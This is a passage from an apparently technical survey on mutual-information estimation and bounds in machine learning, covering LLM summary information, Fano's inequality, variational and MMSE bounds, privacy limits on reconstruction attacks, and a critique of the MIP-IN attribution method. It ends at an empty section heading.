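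Conklin and colleagues hold the text constant so that they can compare values, and they don't claim to estimate the true entropy of the hidden states. The same two phases appeared with 50 random directions instead of 100, though the values changed, and with text from two other datasets, though the values were higher. This is good evidence that the 7-billion-parameter model's states became less distinct by token, as measured by this estimator. The measurements don't show how many bits the model lost, and the theorem on prompts implies that it lost none.

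Comparing soft entropy scores between different models is less reliable than comparing them between checkpoints of one model. Soft entropy depends on the direction of a hidden state and ignores its length. Stretching some coordinates of the hidden states changes the angles between them but not the true mutual information, so two models that hold the same information can get different scores.

### Summaries written by language models

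The text a language model writes is easier to analyse than its hidden states. When a model summarises a document, it normally samples each token from its predicted probabilities, so the summary is a noisy function of the document. We can also compute the probability p(z|x) of a summary z given a document x by multiplying the probabilities of the summary's tokens.

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, use this to study systems in which a small model, the compressor, summarises a long document and a larger model answers a question from the summary. They want a measure of how much the summary retains that doesn't depend on the larger model. The missing part is p(z), the probability of the summary averaged over all possible documents. They replace it with an average over N sampled documents. With M summaries of each document, and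 z_ij as the j-th summary of document x_i, the estimate is

Î(X;Z) = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ ln p(z_ij|x_i) − ln( (1/N) Σₗ p(z_ij|x_l) ) ]

Each term is the log of the ratio between the summary's probability given its own document and its average probability over all the documents. Suppose there are 20 medical records, and a summary has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ given its own record. If the summary contains only general remarks, it is about equally likely given the other 19, and the term is about ln 1, or 0. If it gives a date and a drug that appear in no other record, its probability given each of the others is close to zero. The average is then about 10⁻⁴⁰/20, and the term is about ln 20, which is 3.0 nats or 4.3 bits.

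No summary can score higher than ln N, because the average always includes the summary's own document. InfoNCE has the same ceiling, and the estimator is InfoNCE with ln p(z|x) as the critic. The estimate must be too low whenever the true information exceeds ln N, although He and colleagues call the estimator unbiased. Once a summary identifies its source among the N documents, further details can't raise the score, so a one-line summary that names the patient could score as high as a full page of medical history.

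He and colleagues tested compressors from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families on 20 patient histories and 20 excerpts from companies' financial reports, with 20 summaries of each. Larger compressors generally scored higher. On the patient histories, the largest Qwen and Gemma models reached the ceiling of 3 nats, while the Llama models stayed well below it. On the financial reports, scores levelled off at 3 billion parameters. They saw this mainly when the documents differed a lot from one another, which makes the source of a summary easy to recognise.

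The compressors also received a question, so the quantity of interest is the mutual information between document and summary given the question. The comparison documents should therefore fit the question. Some questions about the patient histories name the patient, which singles out one record, but the estimator still compares the summary against all 20. The estimator can then give a high score for information that was already in the question.

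For most compressors, He and colleagues computed p(z|x) with a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters from another family instead of the compressor itself, because models with 1 to 3 billion parameters sometimes assigned high probabilities to nonsense. On average the result is still a lower bound, because InfoNCE allows any critic, but its tightness depends on the substitute model. On the patient histories, changing the substitute shifted all the scores by a fixed amount and didn't change the trend with compressor size. We can therefore compare two compressors scored with the same substitute and the same documents, as long as neither is at the ceiling. We can't determine from a score of 2 nats alone how much of a document a summary contains.

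He and colleagues also divide the information by the length of the summary to get an information rate. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen compressor conveys 5.5 times as much information per token as the 1.5-billion-parameter one. But its summaries are 4.6 times shorter, so the total information is only about 1.2 times as large, and most of the gain in rate comes from brevity. This is unavoidable near the ceiling, where the total can hardly rise and only the length can change.

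To check whether the scores predict performance, they used 100 web pages and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the correct answer a higher probability given the summary. The correlation between information and perplexity was −0.84 for questions whose answers appear in the text. They describe this in the introduction as a correlation with the information rate, but in the results section and its plot it is with the total information. All the compressors in this comparison were Llama models, and larger ones write better summaries in many ways, so the correlation may partly reflect model size.

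## How Fano's inequality turns information preservation into a reconstruction loss

Instead of estimating mutual information, many researchers train a decoder to recover the input X from an output or representation Y, and treat a low reconstruction error as evidence that Y preserves information about X. They often justify this with Fano's inequality, which gives an upper bound on H(X|Y) based on how often a guess of X from Y is wrong. Decoders for images usually minimise squared error, which a different bound justifies but Fano's inequality does not.

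### The inequality and its proof

Let X take one of M values, and let X̂ be a guess computed from Y that is wrong with probability p. Fano's inequality is

H(X|Y) ≤ H(X|X̂) ≤ H₂(p) + p log(M − 1)

where H₂(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p.

The left-hand part is the data processing inequality. The rest bounds how much information someone who knows the guess still needs to find X. They first ask whether the guess is right, and the answer has an entropy of at most H₂(p). If the guess is right, they know X. If it is wrong, which happens with probability p, M − 1 values remain, with an entropy of at most log(M − 1). The total is therefore at most H₂(p) + p log(M − 1).

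Suppose X is a label with M = 2 equally common values, and a decoder guesses it from Y with 99% accuracy. Then log(M − 1) is zero, and H(X|Y) is at most H₂(0.01), or 0.08 bits, so Y carries at least 0.92 of the possible 1 bit. It may carry more. For example, if Y copies X 98% of the time and is blank otherwise, the best guess is also right 99% of the time, but Y carries 0.98 bits. With 1,000 equally common classes, 80% accuracy means Y carries at least 7.25 of the possible 9.97 bits.

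Many papers use a simpler form, p > (H(X|Y) − 1)/log₂ M. *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning* (Morishita, Morio et al., 2022) points out that this form is useless for two classes, because H(X|Y) is then at most 1 bit and the right-hand side is never positive. The paper also stresses that H(X|X̂) can be well above H(X|Y) if the decoder is weak. For example, when several classifiers vote on a label, voting can discard information in their separate predictions.

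### From preserved information to squared error

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, use Fano's inequality to derive the loss for a network that attributes a classifier's output to its input. X is the input, Y is the output, and a function g maps the output back to the input space, which gives a signal S = g(Y). The derivation runs as follows:

1. S should preserve the information that Y carries about X, so make |I(X;S) − I(X;Y)| as small as possible.
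2. I(X;S) can't exceed I(X;Y), which is fixed for a trained network, so maximise I(X;g(Y)).
3. This equals H(X) − H(X|g(Y)), and H(X) is fixed, so minimise H(X|g(Y)).
4. Fano's inequality gives an upper bound on H(X|g(Y)), so minimise the probability that g(Y) differs from X.
5. Assume that X and g(Y) are normally distributed. Minimising the MSE should then minimise that probability, so minimise the MSE.

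The steps up to H(X|g(Y)) are correct if the quantities are finite, but they give no reason for g(Y) to look like X, because any invertible g preserves all the information. If a classifier outputs ten scores, for example, g could write them into ten pixels and leave the others blank. When I(X;Y) is infinite, as it often is for deterministic networks, I(X;g(Y)) is infinite for many choices of g, so maximising it doesn't select one.

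When we replace H(X|g(Y)) with its upper bound, a low bound still guarantees a low entropy. But minimizing the error rate doesn't always minimize the entropy. For example, the output of the network that labels four pictures "cat" or "not cat" lets us guess the picture correctly half the time and carries 0.81 bits of information about it. If the "animal" or "vehicle" network mislabels 1% of its pictures, its output lets us guess correctly only 49.5% of the time but carries 0.92 bits.

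For images, the upper bound is usually too high to be useful. A 28 × 28 image with 256 grey levels has 256^784 possible values, so log₂ M is 6,272 bits. In Fano's inequality, a reconstruction counts as an error even if it misses only one pixel by one grey level. If the decoder never matches an image exactly, p is 1 and the bound is 6,272 bits, which is the highest entropy that such images can have.

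Even an excellent decoder hardly improves on this. If it gets each pixel exactly right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole image right 0.04% of the time, and the bound is 6,270 bits. Applying the inequality to each pixel separately and summing gives a much better bound of 126 bits. But the per-pixel approach requires a decoder that chooses exact grey levels, as a text decoder chooses tokens, whereas a decoder trained on squared error outputs approximate values.

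The step from error probability to MSE fails even under its own assumption. If X and g(Y) are jointly normal, they are continuous, so they differ with probability 1 unless g recovers X perfectly. Reducing the MSE without reaching zero therefore doesn't change the error probability. With discrete values, minimizing the MSE can even increase the error probability. If a pixel is black (0) 60% of the time and white (255) 40% of the time, guessing black is wrong 40% of the time, but the guess with the lowest MSE is a grey of 102, which is always wrong.

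### Squared error as a variational bound

We can justify squared error without Fano's inequality. Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, proposed training with the following bound. Let q(x|y) be any decoder that gives a probability distribution over inputs for each y. Then

I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + E[ln q(X|Y)]

The bound holds because H(X|Y) is the average of −ln p(X|Y), where p is the true distribution of X given Y. Using q instead of p raises this average by the KL divergence D(p(x|y)‖q(x|y)), averaged over y, which is never negative. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) gives this averaged divergence as the exact gap between the bound and the mutual information, so the gap is zero when the decoder q equals p. For continuous X, the differential entropy h(X) replaces H(X).

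Now let q be a Gaussian centred on a reconstruction g(y), with the same variance v in each of the d coordinates. Write MSE for the total squared error, E‖X − g(Y)‖². The average of −ln q is then

(d/2) ln(2πv) + MSE/(2v)

which is lowest when v is MSE/d. Inserting that value gives

I(X;Y) ≥ h(X) − (d/2) ln(2πe · MSE/d)

The right-hand side rises as the MSE falls for any distributions of X and Y, normal or not. Minimising squared error therefore maximises a lower bound on mutual information, as Deng and colleagues wanted. The loss is a variational bound whose decoder must be a Gaussian of constant width.

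The bound is exact when the errors have that shape. For a Gaussian pair with correlation 0.9, the best reconstruction of X is 0.9Y, with an MSE of 0.19. The bound is −½ ln 0.19, or 0.83 nats, which is the true mutual information.

The bound gives no information when Y is the absolute value of a standard normal X. Y then determines everything about X except its sign. But given Y, X is equally likely to be Y or −Y, so the reconstruction with the lowest mean squared error (MSE) is always 0. Its MSE is 1, the same as without Y, so the bound is zero.

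| Y, computed or observed for a standard normal X | Best reconstruction | MSE | Gaussian-decoder bound | True mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with correlation 0.9 to X | 0.9Y | 0.19 | 1.2 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Sign of X | 0.80 or −0.80 | 0.36 | 0.73 bits | 1 bit |
| Absolute value of X | 0 | 1 | 0 bits | infinite |

A researcher comparing reconstruction losses would conclude that the sign is informative and the absolute value is not, even though the absolute value carries far more information.

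A richer decoder corrects this. Suppose q puts half its probability in a narrow peak at y and half in another at −y. If each peak has a standard deviation of 0.01, the bound is at least 4.4 nats (6.4 bits), and it grows without limit as the peaks narrow.

Smaller changes to the decoder can also raise the bound. Suppose a decoder for 784-pixel images has an error variance of 0.01 in half of the pixels and 1 in the other half. Giving each pixel its own variance instead of a shared one raises the bound by 635 nats without changing the reconstructions.

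If we train the encoder too, the choice of decoder also affects which representation it learns. Barber and Agakov call autoencoders trained on squared error a "sub-optimal special case" of maximising mutual information, and show a dataset for which PCA keeps the wrong direction. One simple example is four equally likely points, (1, 100), (2, −100), (3, −100) and (4, 100). PCA keeps the vertical coordinate because it varies more, but that coordinate gives only 1 bit about which point was drawn, while the horizontal coordinate gives 2 bits. A nonlinear decoder can compute the vertical coordinate from the horizontal one, but a linear decoder can't.

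Richer decoders need more training data and computation, and they overfit more easily, so researchers have to compute the bound on new examples. They may also give several possible reconstructions instead of one. For Y = |X|, there are two candidates for X, and their average is misleading. A decoder that predicts each pixel from Y and the previous pixels can also achieve a low loss largely by learning what images look like in general, so we need to know h(X) to find out how much Y contributed.

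### Optimising the bound and reporting bits

We can ignore h(X) during training because it depends only on the data and doesn't affect which decoder is best. *Escaping Local Views* (2026), a paper on interpretable multi-agent reinforcement learning, explains its reconstruction loss by dropping the entropy of the environment's state from the Barber–Agakov bound and training a decoder on the remaining term. The loss is meant to make a set of learned concepts preserve information about that state.

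To report a number of bits, we need h(X) again, because the term that contains the MSE depends on the units. For 28 × 28 images, rescaling the pixels from 0–255 to 0–1 changes that term and h(X) by the same 4,344 nats. A guaranteed lower bound on the mutual information requires a guaranteed lower bound on h(X), and McAllester and Stratos proved that samples alone can't guarantee a high lower bound on h(X).

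Replacing the entropy of X with that of a Gaussian with the same variance can make the bound too high, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. The bound then becomes −(d/2) ln(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance that the decoder recovers. If X is a fair coin with values −1 and 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 3.3 bits, although X has only 1 bit of entropy.

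Digital images need another correction, because h(X) is minus infinity for discrete variables. A common solution is to add uniform noise one grey level wide to each pixel. This leaves the mutual information with Y unchanged and makes the differential entropy equal to H(X), so that

I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) − (d/2) log₂(2πe(MSE/d + 1/12)) bits

Suppose our 28 × 28 images have an entropy of 1,000 bits. A perfect reconstruction then proves only that Y carries at least 800 bits, because a Gaussian is a poor model of uniform noise. The bound falls to zero when the typical error reaches half a grey level. Separate variances for each pixel would help, especially if many pixels are always black. But reconstructions that look good to us can easily be off by several grey levels, and the decoder's MSE may then prove nothing about how many bits Y carries.

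### Versions of Fano's inequality that accept near misses

*How Breakable Is Privacy* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies Fano's inequality to attacks that reconstruct images from a network's features, but with a looser definition of error. It counts a reconstruction as correct if it is semantically equivalent or perceptually similar to the original. The standard inequality doesn't allow this, because its proof assumes that a correct guess leaves no uncertainty about the original.

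Duchi and Wainwright (2013), in *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation*, give a version that does. Let P be the probability that the guess is further than a distance t from X. Count how many values lie within t of each possible value, and write N_max for the largest count and N_min for the smallest. Then

H(X|X̂) ≤ H₂(P) + P log(M − N_min) + (1 − P) log N_max

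The proof is the same, except that we ask whether the guess is within t of X. If it is, X can still take up to N_max values instead of one.

Suppose a decoder always gets every pixel of a 28 × 28 image right to within one grey level. Given the reconstruction, each pixel then has at most three possible values, so H(X|X̂) is at most 784 × log₂ 3, or 1,243 bits. With a tolerance of ten grey levels, the bound is 3,444 bits. To derive a similar bound from perceptual similarity, we would need to know how many images look similar to a given one.

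Duchi and Wainwright also give a version for continuous variables spread evenly over a region, with volumes in place of counts. It can connect squared error to Fano's inequality. By Markov's inequality, the probability of an error larger than t is at most MSE/t², so a low MSE means that X usually lies in a small ball around its reconstruction. In high dimensions, the logarithm of the volume of a ball with radius √MSE is about (d/2) ln(2πe · MSE/d). The Gaussian-decoder bound subtracts this term from h(X).

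Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon founded, gives the best guarantee that an average error can provide. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest mutual information that X can have with any reconstruction whose average error is at most D. If a decoder reaches an error of D, then

I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;g(Y)) ≥ R(D)

For squared error, the Gaussian-decoder bound is a lower bound on R(D) and equals it in the Gaussian example above. Computing R(D) itself requires the distribution of X, and even R(D) wouldn't help with Y = |X|. The MSE is 1, which we can also achieve by always guessing 0, so R(1) = 0. A single squared error therefore can't show that the absolute value is informative, however we convert the error into bits.

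### Squared errors at every noise level

A whole series of squared errors can determine mutual information exactly. Guo, Shamai and Verdú (2005), in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, consider a noisy copy of X,

X_s = √s X + N

where N is standard Gaussian noise and s is the signal-to-noise ratio. Write mmse(s) for the lowest MSE with which any decoder can recover X from X_s. They prove that, for any X with finite variance,

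dI(X;X_s)/ds = ½ mmse(s)

in nats. For a standard normal X, for example, I(X;X_s) is ½ ln(1 + s) and mmse(s) is 1/(1 + s).

The proof raises the signal-to-noise ratio in very small steps. Going from s to s + δ is equivalent to receiving a second, extremely noisy copy of X with ratio δ. A copy that noisy carries about (δ/2) Var(X) nats of information about X, whatever the distribution of X. After we have seen X_s, the remaining variance of X averages mmse(s), so the second copy adds about (δ/2) mmse(s) nats.

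To measure information between X and another variable Y, we compare the errors of two denoisers, one of which also sees Y:

I(X;Y) = ½ ∫ [mmse(s) − mmse(s|Y)] ds

with s running from 0 to infinity. At s = 0 the noisy copy is pure noise, so mmse(0|Y) is the ordinary reconstruction loss. For Y = |X|, the two errors are equal at that point. But a moderately noisy copy of X usually shows its sign, and a decoder that also knows |X| can then recover X almost perfectly. Up to s = 10,000, the integral is at least 3.9 nats, and it grows without limit. The formula that the MINDE estimator uses is another form of this identity, because the best denoiser also determines the score.

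Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, already contain such denoisers. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a pretrained image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, to measure the mutual information between a caption and an image. Because the squared error is a sum over coordinates, the method can also divide this information among the pixels to map where in the image a word matters. Holding the rest of the caption fixed gives the word's conditional information.

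They tested the measure on a benchmark called ARO, where a model has to pick an image's true caption over altered versions. On captions about relations between objects, its accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 50.0% for an earlier method that ranked captions by the denoising error and 51.4% for OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text. The measure was more accurate than OpenCLIP for the relation "sitting on" (78.9% against 49.7%) but less accurate for "beneath" (50% against 90%).

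These scores use the squared difference between the two denoisers' predictions instead of the difference between their squared errors, which has the same average if the denoisers are optimal but varies more. For a single image, however, the score also rises when a caption pushes the prediction in the wrong direction.

The identity is exact only for optimal denoisers. Kong and colleagues note that the two errors enter with opposite signs, so their estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (2026) applies the same framework to the order in which features appear during generation. Earlier work had suggested that large-scale structure appears before fine detail.

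### A floor on an attacker's error

Privacy researchers use these inequalities in the opposite direction, to show that if a model reveals little information about private data, no attacker can reliably recover the data with any decoder.

Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, consider an attacker who tries to recover part of a training record, such as a ten-digit number. When all such numbers are equally likely, the number has 33.2 bits of entropy. If the model reveals at most 10 bits about it, then by Fano's inequality the attacker guesses right at most about a third of the time.

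This limit is the same for models that give an attacker very different chances of success. A model that reveals the whole number 30% of the time and nothing otherwise leaks 10 bits on average. So does one that always reveals the first three digits, but the attacker then has only a one in 10 million chance of guessing the whole number. Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi also warn that only exact guesses count. If a person is 49, a guess of 50 is as wrong as a guess of 40, so they suggest grouping ages into ranges.

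In *An Extension of Fano's Inequality for Characterizing Model Susceptibility*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2020) extend the inequality to allow some errors when an attacker guesses which records a model was trained on. If each of 1,000 records had a 50% chance of being in the training data, and the model reveals 100 bits about which ones were, their formula gives a probability of at least 81% that the attacker makes more than 100 errors. On three image datasets, they found correlations of 0.955 to 0.996 between estimated mutual information and attack success. They added small noise to the weights before estimating mutual information because the networks were deterministic, so the estimates depend on the choice of noise.

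The limit on an attacker also depends on how predictable the data are. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh, 2026) limits the chance of recovering a prompt exactly from a language model's activations to (I + 1)/log₂ M, where M is the number of possible prompts. As Duchi and Wainwright state, this form of the inequality requires all values to be equally likely, and prompts are not. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and prompts of 20 tokens, log₂ M is 299 bits, so the formula implies that an attacker who learns nothing (I = 0) succeeds at most 0.33% of the time. But if 5% of users send the same prompt, an attacker who always guesses that prompt succeeds 5% of the time.

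Noorbakhsh and colleagues also show that relying on a single decoder can be misleading. They tested a defence that adds a learned correction to the activations. Such a correction is usually invertible, in which case it removes no information. The attacker trained alongside the defence recovered only about 50% of the tokens, but a new attacker trained on the same protected activations recovered more than 85%.

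For squared error, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, prove that any attacker who reconstructs X from features Z has an error of at least

MSE/d ≥ e^(2h(X|Z)/d) / (2πe)

This is the Gaussian-decoder bound rearranged. To use it as a guarantee, we need a lower bound on h(X|Z). They derive one by assuming that the features follow a mixture of Gaussians with added Gaussian noise. Their bound still contains the unknown entropy of X, so they can use it to train a more private network, but not to calculate how large an attacker's error must be. A large error doesn't ensure privacy either. For example, an attacker who sees |X| can't reduce the MSE below 1, but knows that X is one of two values.

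## An experiment that attributes a classifier's output by reconstructing its input

Deng and colleagues used their reconstruction loss to build an attribution method for image classifiers, the Mutual Information Preserving Inverse Network (MIP-IN). It maps a class score back to a signal the size of the image, which ideally contains the part of the image that the score carries information about.

The paper criticizes earlier methods that also work backwards through a network for two reasons. Many produce clear pictures that have little to do with the network's decision. The methods also give only relative importance scores, so a pixel's low score doesn't guarantee that the output is independent of that pixel.

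### From a class score back to the pixels

MIP-IN needs a trained classifier and a set of images. It has five steps:

1. Run the images through the classifier. For each image, record every layer's activations and which neurons are active (above zero). Max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small region, so record where that value was.
2. Choose a class and take its score, Y_c.
3. Fit an inverse for the last layer. It predicts the activations that entered the layer from Y_c, with the lowest possible mean squared error.
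4. For each image, set the prediction to zero for every neuron that was inactive.
5. Use the result to fit an inverse for the layer below, and repeat steps 4 and 5 down to the pixels.

In a dense layer, where every output depends on every input, the inverse is a matrix V with a closed-form solution. If s is the signal arriving from above and h is the vector of activations to reconstruct, then

V = E[h sᵀ] E[s sᵀ]⁻¹

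This is ordinary linear regression. For convolutional layers, MIP-IN uses transposed filters, which spread each value back over the patch of inputs that produced it. For max-pooling layers, it returns each value to its recorded position and puts zeros elsewhere.

With the masks and pooling positions fixed, every step is linear, so the whole chain is a product:

S = V₁ M₁ V₂ M₂ … V_L · Y_c

Each V is an inverse, and each M applies the mask or pooling positions recorded for this image. The attribution is the product of everything in front of Y_c, which has one number for each input value.

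### The first inverse as a regression

The first inverse has only one predictor, the class score. If we measure the activations and the score relative to their averages, the formula for V reduces to

v = cov(h, Y_c) / var(Y_c)

Each neuron's entry is the slope of a line fitted to its activations against the class score. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues had already used this formula in their PatternNet method, in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017). They derived it by requiring that the input minus the signal be uncorrelated with the output.

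The last layer computes Y_c = w·h + b, so cov(h, Y_c) equals Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Therefore

v = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

The network provides w, but Σ also depends on which images we use. The inverse points in the same direction as the weights if the neurons are uncorrelated and vary equally. Otherwise it also reflects which activations tend to occur together.

Kindermans and colleagues give an example with two inputs, y + ε and ε, where ε is a disturbance independent of y. A linear model recovers y by subtracting the second input from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. The regression gives 1 and 0. The second input gets no attribution because it is independent of y, but raising it by 1 would lower the output by 1.

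The regression can also give a high value to an input that the model ignores. For example, if a model outputs its first input and ignores its second, but the two are always equal in the data, both get a value of 1.

These answers are reasonable if we want to know how much we can learn about the output from each input alone, as Deng and colleagues do, but they can be wrong about which inputs the network uses. The output can still change when we change a pixel with a low attribution, so MIP-IN doesn't fully solve the problem with relative importance scores.

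### Information taken from the input

The derivation of the loss relies on the data processing inequality, which requires the signal S to be a function of the output Y alone. MIP-IN also uses masks and pooling positions, which it takes from the forward pass on the original image. The inequality then gives only

I(X;S) ≤ I(X; Y, masks, positions)

A small network shows how much difference this makes. Its input x is a standard normal variable, and it has two hidden neurons. One outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The network adds their outputs to get |x|, which contains no information about the sign of x.

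MIP-IN's first inverse predicts half the output for each hidden neuron. The mask then sets the prediction for the inactive neuron to zero. If x is 3, the signal is (1.5, 0), and if x is −3, it is (0, 1.5). The second inverse learns to multiply the first number by 2 and the second by −2, which recovers x exactly. The sign is always correct because the mask contains it.

In a large network, a mask can carry far more information than a class score. The last block of convolutional features in the image classifier VGG19 has 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 values, so a mask for it can carry up to 25,088 bits, while a class score stored as a 32-bit number can carry at most 32 bits.

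Without masks and pooling positions, the product of inverses would be the same for every image, so MIP-IN would give one fixed template per class, and the score would change only its brightness. Anything in the map that depends on where the object is in a particular photograph must therefore come from the masks or pooling positions. Deng and colleagues deliberately use the masks to adapt a general explanation to a specific input. But the masks reflect the network's response to the whole image, including parts that don't affect the chosen class.

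Earlier work shows how much pooling positions can contribute to a picture. Their use comes from Deconvnet, a method that runs a convolutional network in reverse to show what activated a neuron. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which describes the method, notes that the positions are specific to each image, so the reconstruction from a single activation resembles a small piece of the original. *Inverting Visual Representations* (2016) calls the positions extra information beyond the high-level activations.

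*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that Deconvnet fails completely without these positions. The paper tested this on a network trained without max-pooling, which was added only afterwards, and this may have made the results worse. But *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) found a similar effect in a three-layer network with random weights. Deconvnet's pictures looked like noise until the researchers added a max-pooling layer, which made the image recognisable. A random network has learned nothing about cats, so a recognisable cat isn't evidence of how a network identifies one.

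### Putting the signal back into the network

Deng and colleagues want the signal to keep everything the output depends on (completeness) and leave out the rest (minimality). To test completeness, they gave three models the reconstructed signal instead of the original input. The output scores changed by 10.1%, 16.5% and 21.1%.

This shows that the signals preserve much of what the network responds to, but not that the information came from the output. A copy of the input would leave the score unchanged, and in the network that computes |x|, the signal is such a copy even though the output doesn't determine the input. We also can't tell from the percentages whether the predicted class stayed the same. If the top two scores are 10 and 9, a 10% drop in the higher one produces a tie.

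A useful control would combine the masks and positions from the image with inverses fitted to a different class. If the scores changed about as little as with the original inverses, most of the match would come from the masks and positions.

Deng and colleagues measured reconstruction and agreement with other criteria in their experiments, but they didn't estimate the mutual information between the input and either the output or the signal. The method's name describes the aim of its derivation.

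### Agreement with bounding boxes

For photographs from ImageNet, a large dataset of labelled images, Deng and colleagues compared the maps with bounding boxes, rectangles that people had drawn around the objects. Their measure, from *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020), is the share of the n pixels with the highest attribution that lies inside the box, where n is the number of pixels in the box.

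| Classifier | MIP-IN | Best other method tested |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.648 | 0.518 |
| ResNet50 | 0.662 | 0.541 |

These are large improvements, but the comparison left out a strong attribution method that Schulz and colleagues had already introduced. It adds noise to activations, and it scored 0.620 on ResNet50. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Schulz and colleagues reported lower scores for two older methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, than Deng and colleagues did. MIP-IN would probably outperform the noise method by much less than it outperforms the methods in the table, and it might not outperform it at all.

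The low resolution of the maps may also have helped. MIP-IN's maps for ImageNet had 7 × 7 values, which Deng and colleagues enlarged to the size of the image, so in a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels each value covers a square of 32 × 32. This produces smooth regions, which can fill a box better than scattered pixels or thin edges. In Schulz and colleagues' tests on ResNet50, Grad-CAM, which also uses the last convolutional layer, scored 0.465, while plain pixel-level gradients scored 0.259. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) warns that applying methods at different layers skews any comparison, so it evaluates them all at the same layers.

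Deng and colleagues also fitted the ImageNet inverses on the same validation images they used for this test. They didn't give the inverses the boxes, so the inverses couldn't learn them directly, but the scores don't show how well the method works on new photographs.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a map identifies what the network used to classify the image. In an example from Schulz and colleagues, the map for a photograph of a locomotive highlights the tracks. The map may be wrong, or the network may classify trains by their tracks, in which case a correct map would score badly.

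MIP-IN could have the opposite problem. Suppose the class score depends only on neurons that detect tracks, but the same layer also has neurons that detect locomotives. Locomotives and tracks usually appear together, so the locomotive neurons covary with the class score, and the first inverse gives them a high value. The map would highlight the locomotive and score well, even though the class score doesn't depend on the locomotive neurons.

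We can test a map more directly by changing the image and measuring how the output changes. Kindermans and colleagues did this on VGG16 with maps based on several estimates of the signal. They replaced patches of 9 by 9 pixels with their average colour, starting with those that had the highest attribution. If a map is good, the network's confidence should fall quickly. Only a random order did worse than the maps based on the linear regression. Fitting separate regressions for active and inactive neurons gave the best result by a large margin. MIP-IN's masks also distinguish active from inactive neurons, so it may do better than the plain regression, but the bounding-box results don't show whether it does.

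### Sensitivity to the class

The best argument for MIP-IN is that its maps change when we choose a different class to explain. Many older methods fail this basic requirement. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) compared maps for the correct class with maps for a randomly chosen one, using 200 ImageNet photographs, and found that several popular methods gave almost identical maps for both.

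Sixt and colleagues traced this to the way these methods multiply one matrix per layer. Some of the methods use only matrices without negative entries, and multiplying many such matrices usually brings the columns of the product closer to a single direction. The result then points in almost the same direction whichever class we start from, and only its size changes.

They found that PatternNet also tends towards a single direction, because its regressions multiply the weights by the covariance matrix. For example, suppose two uncorrelated neurons have variances of 100 and 1, and the weights for two classes are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The weights are perpendicular, but multiplying them by the covariance matrix gives (100, 1) and (100, −1), which are almost parallel. MIP-IN's first inverse has the same property. However, its later inverses use all the neurons in a layer together, whereas PatternNet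 treats each neuron separately.

Deng and colleagues tested class sensitivity and found that MIP-IN's maps do differ between classes. On MNIST, the distance between maps for different classes was 5.53 for MIP-IN and 7.18 for plain gradients, so MIP-IN was less sensitive than the simplest method by this measure. A larger distance isn't always better, because maps of random noise would also differ. But MIP-IN's result is an advantage over methods whose maps hardly change.

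Class sensitivity alone doesn't show that a map explains the decision. MIP-IN fits a separate first regression for each class score, so its maps should differ somewhat between classes. Sixt and colleagues also used a test that replaces the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checks whether the maps change. Deng and colleagues didn't run this test on MIP-IN.

A randomisation test would require refitting the inverses. If we randomised only the last layer and kept the old inverses, the map couldn't change, because the masks and positions come from the layers below. Schulz and colleagues left a method related to PatternNet out of their randomisation test for a similar reason. With new inverses, the test would show how much of a MIP-IN map depends on what the network has learned.

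### Related methods since 2021

There seems to be no independent evaluation of MIP-IN, but later work has used parts of the idea. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) trains an autoencoder to produce a mask that hides irrelevant pixels while preserving both the prediction and the activations of several layers. The method checks the explanation by running the network forwards on the masked image, so it doesn't need to invert each layer. This check shows that the visible pixels are enough to produce a similar response, but other sets of pixels may be enough too. Hiding parts of an image can also create inputs unlike any in the training data.

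The most similar recent work is the October 2026 study by Spiridonov and colleagues, whose linear decoder for each layer also has a closed-form solution. The decoder starts from the layer's full output instead of a class score, and it isn't separately given masks or pooling positions. They fitted it on patches from 40,000 images and tested it on patches from 8,000 others.

In seven of nine ImageNet classifiers, the share of the input's variance that the decoder recovered fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers with filters larger than one pixel. The number of directions in which the input varied, relative to the number of output channels, predicted recovery more consistently than depth did.

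Spiridonov and colleagues also replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones and refitted the decoder. In 10 of 13 networks, including four trained on smaller images, the decoder recovered slightly more on average from the random layers. The average difference ranged from 10 percentage points in favour of random weights to 4 points in favour of trained ones. A good reconstruction can therefore result from the network's architecture and the regularities of its inputs rather than from what it has learned.

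## Variational bounds used to select input features and limit a layer's information

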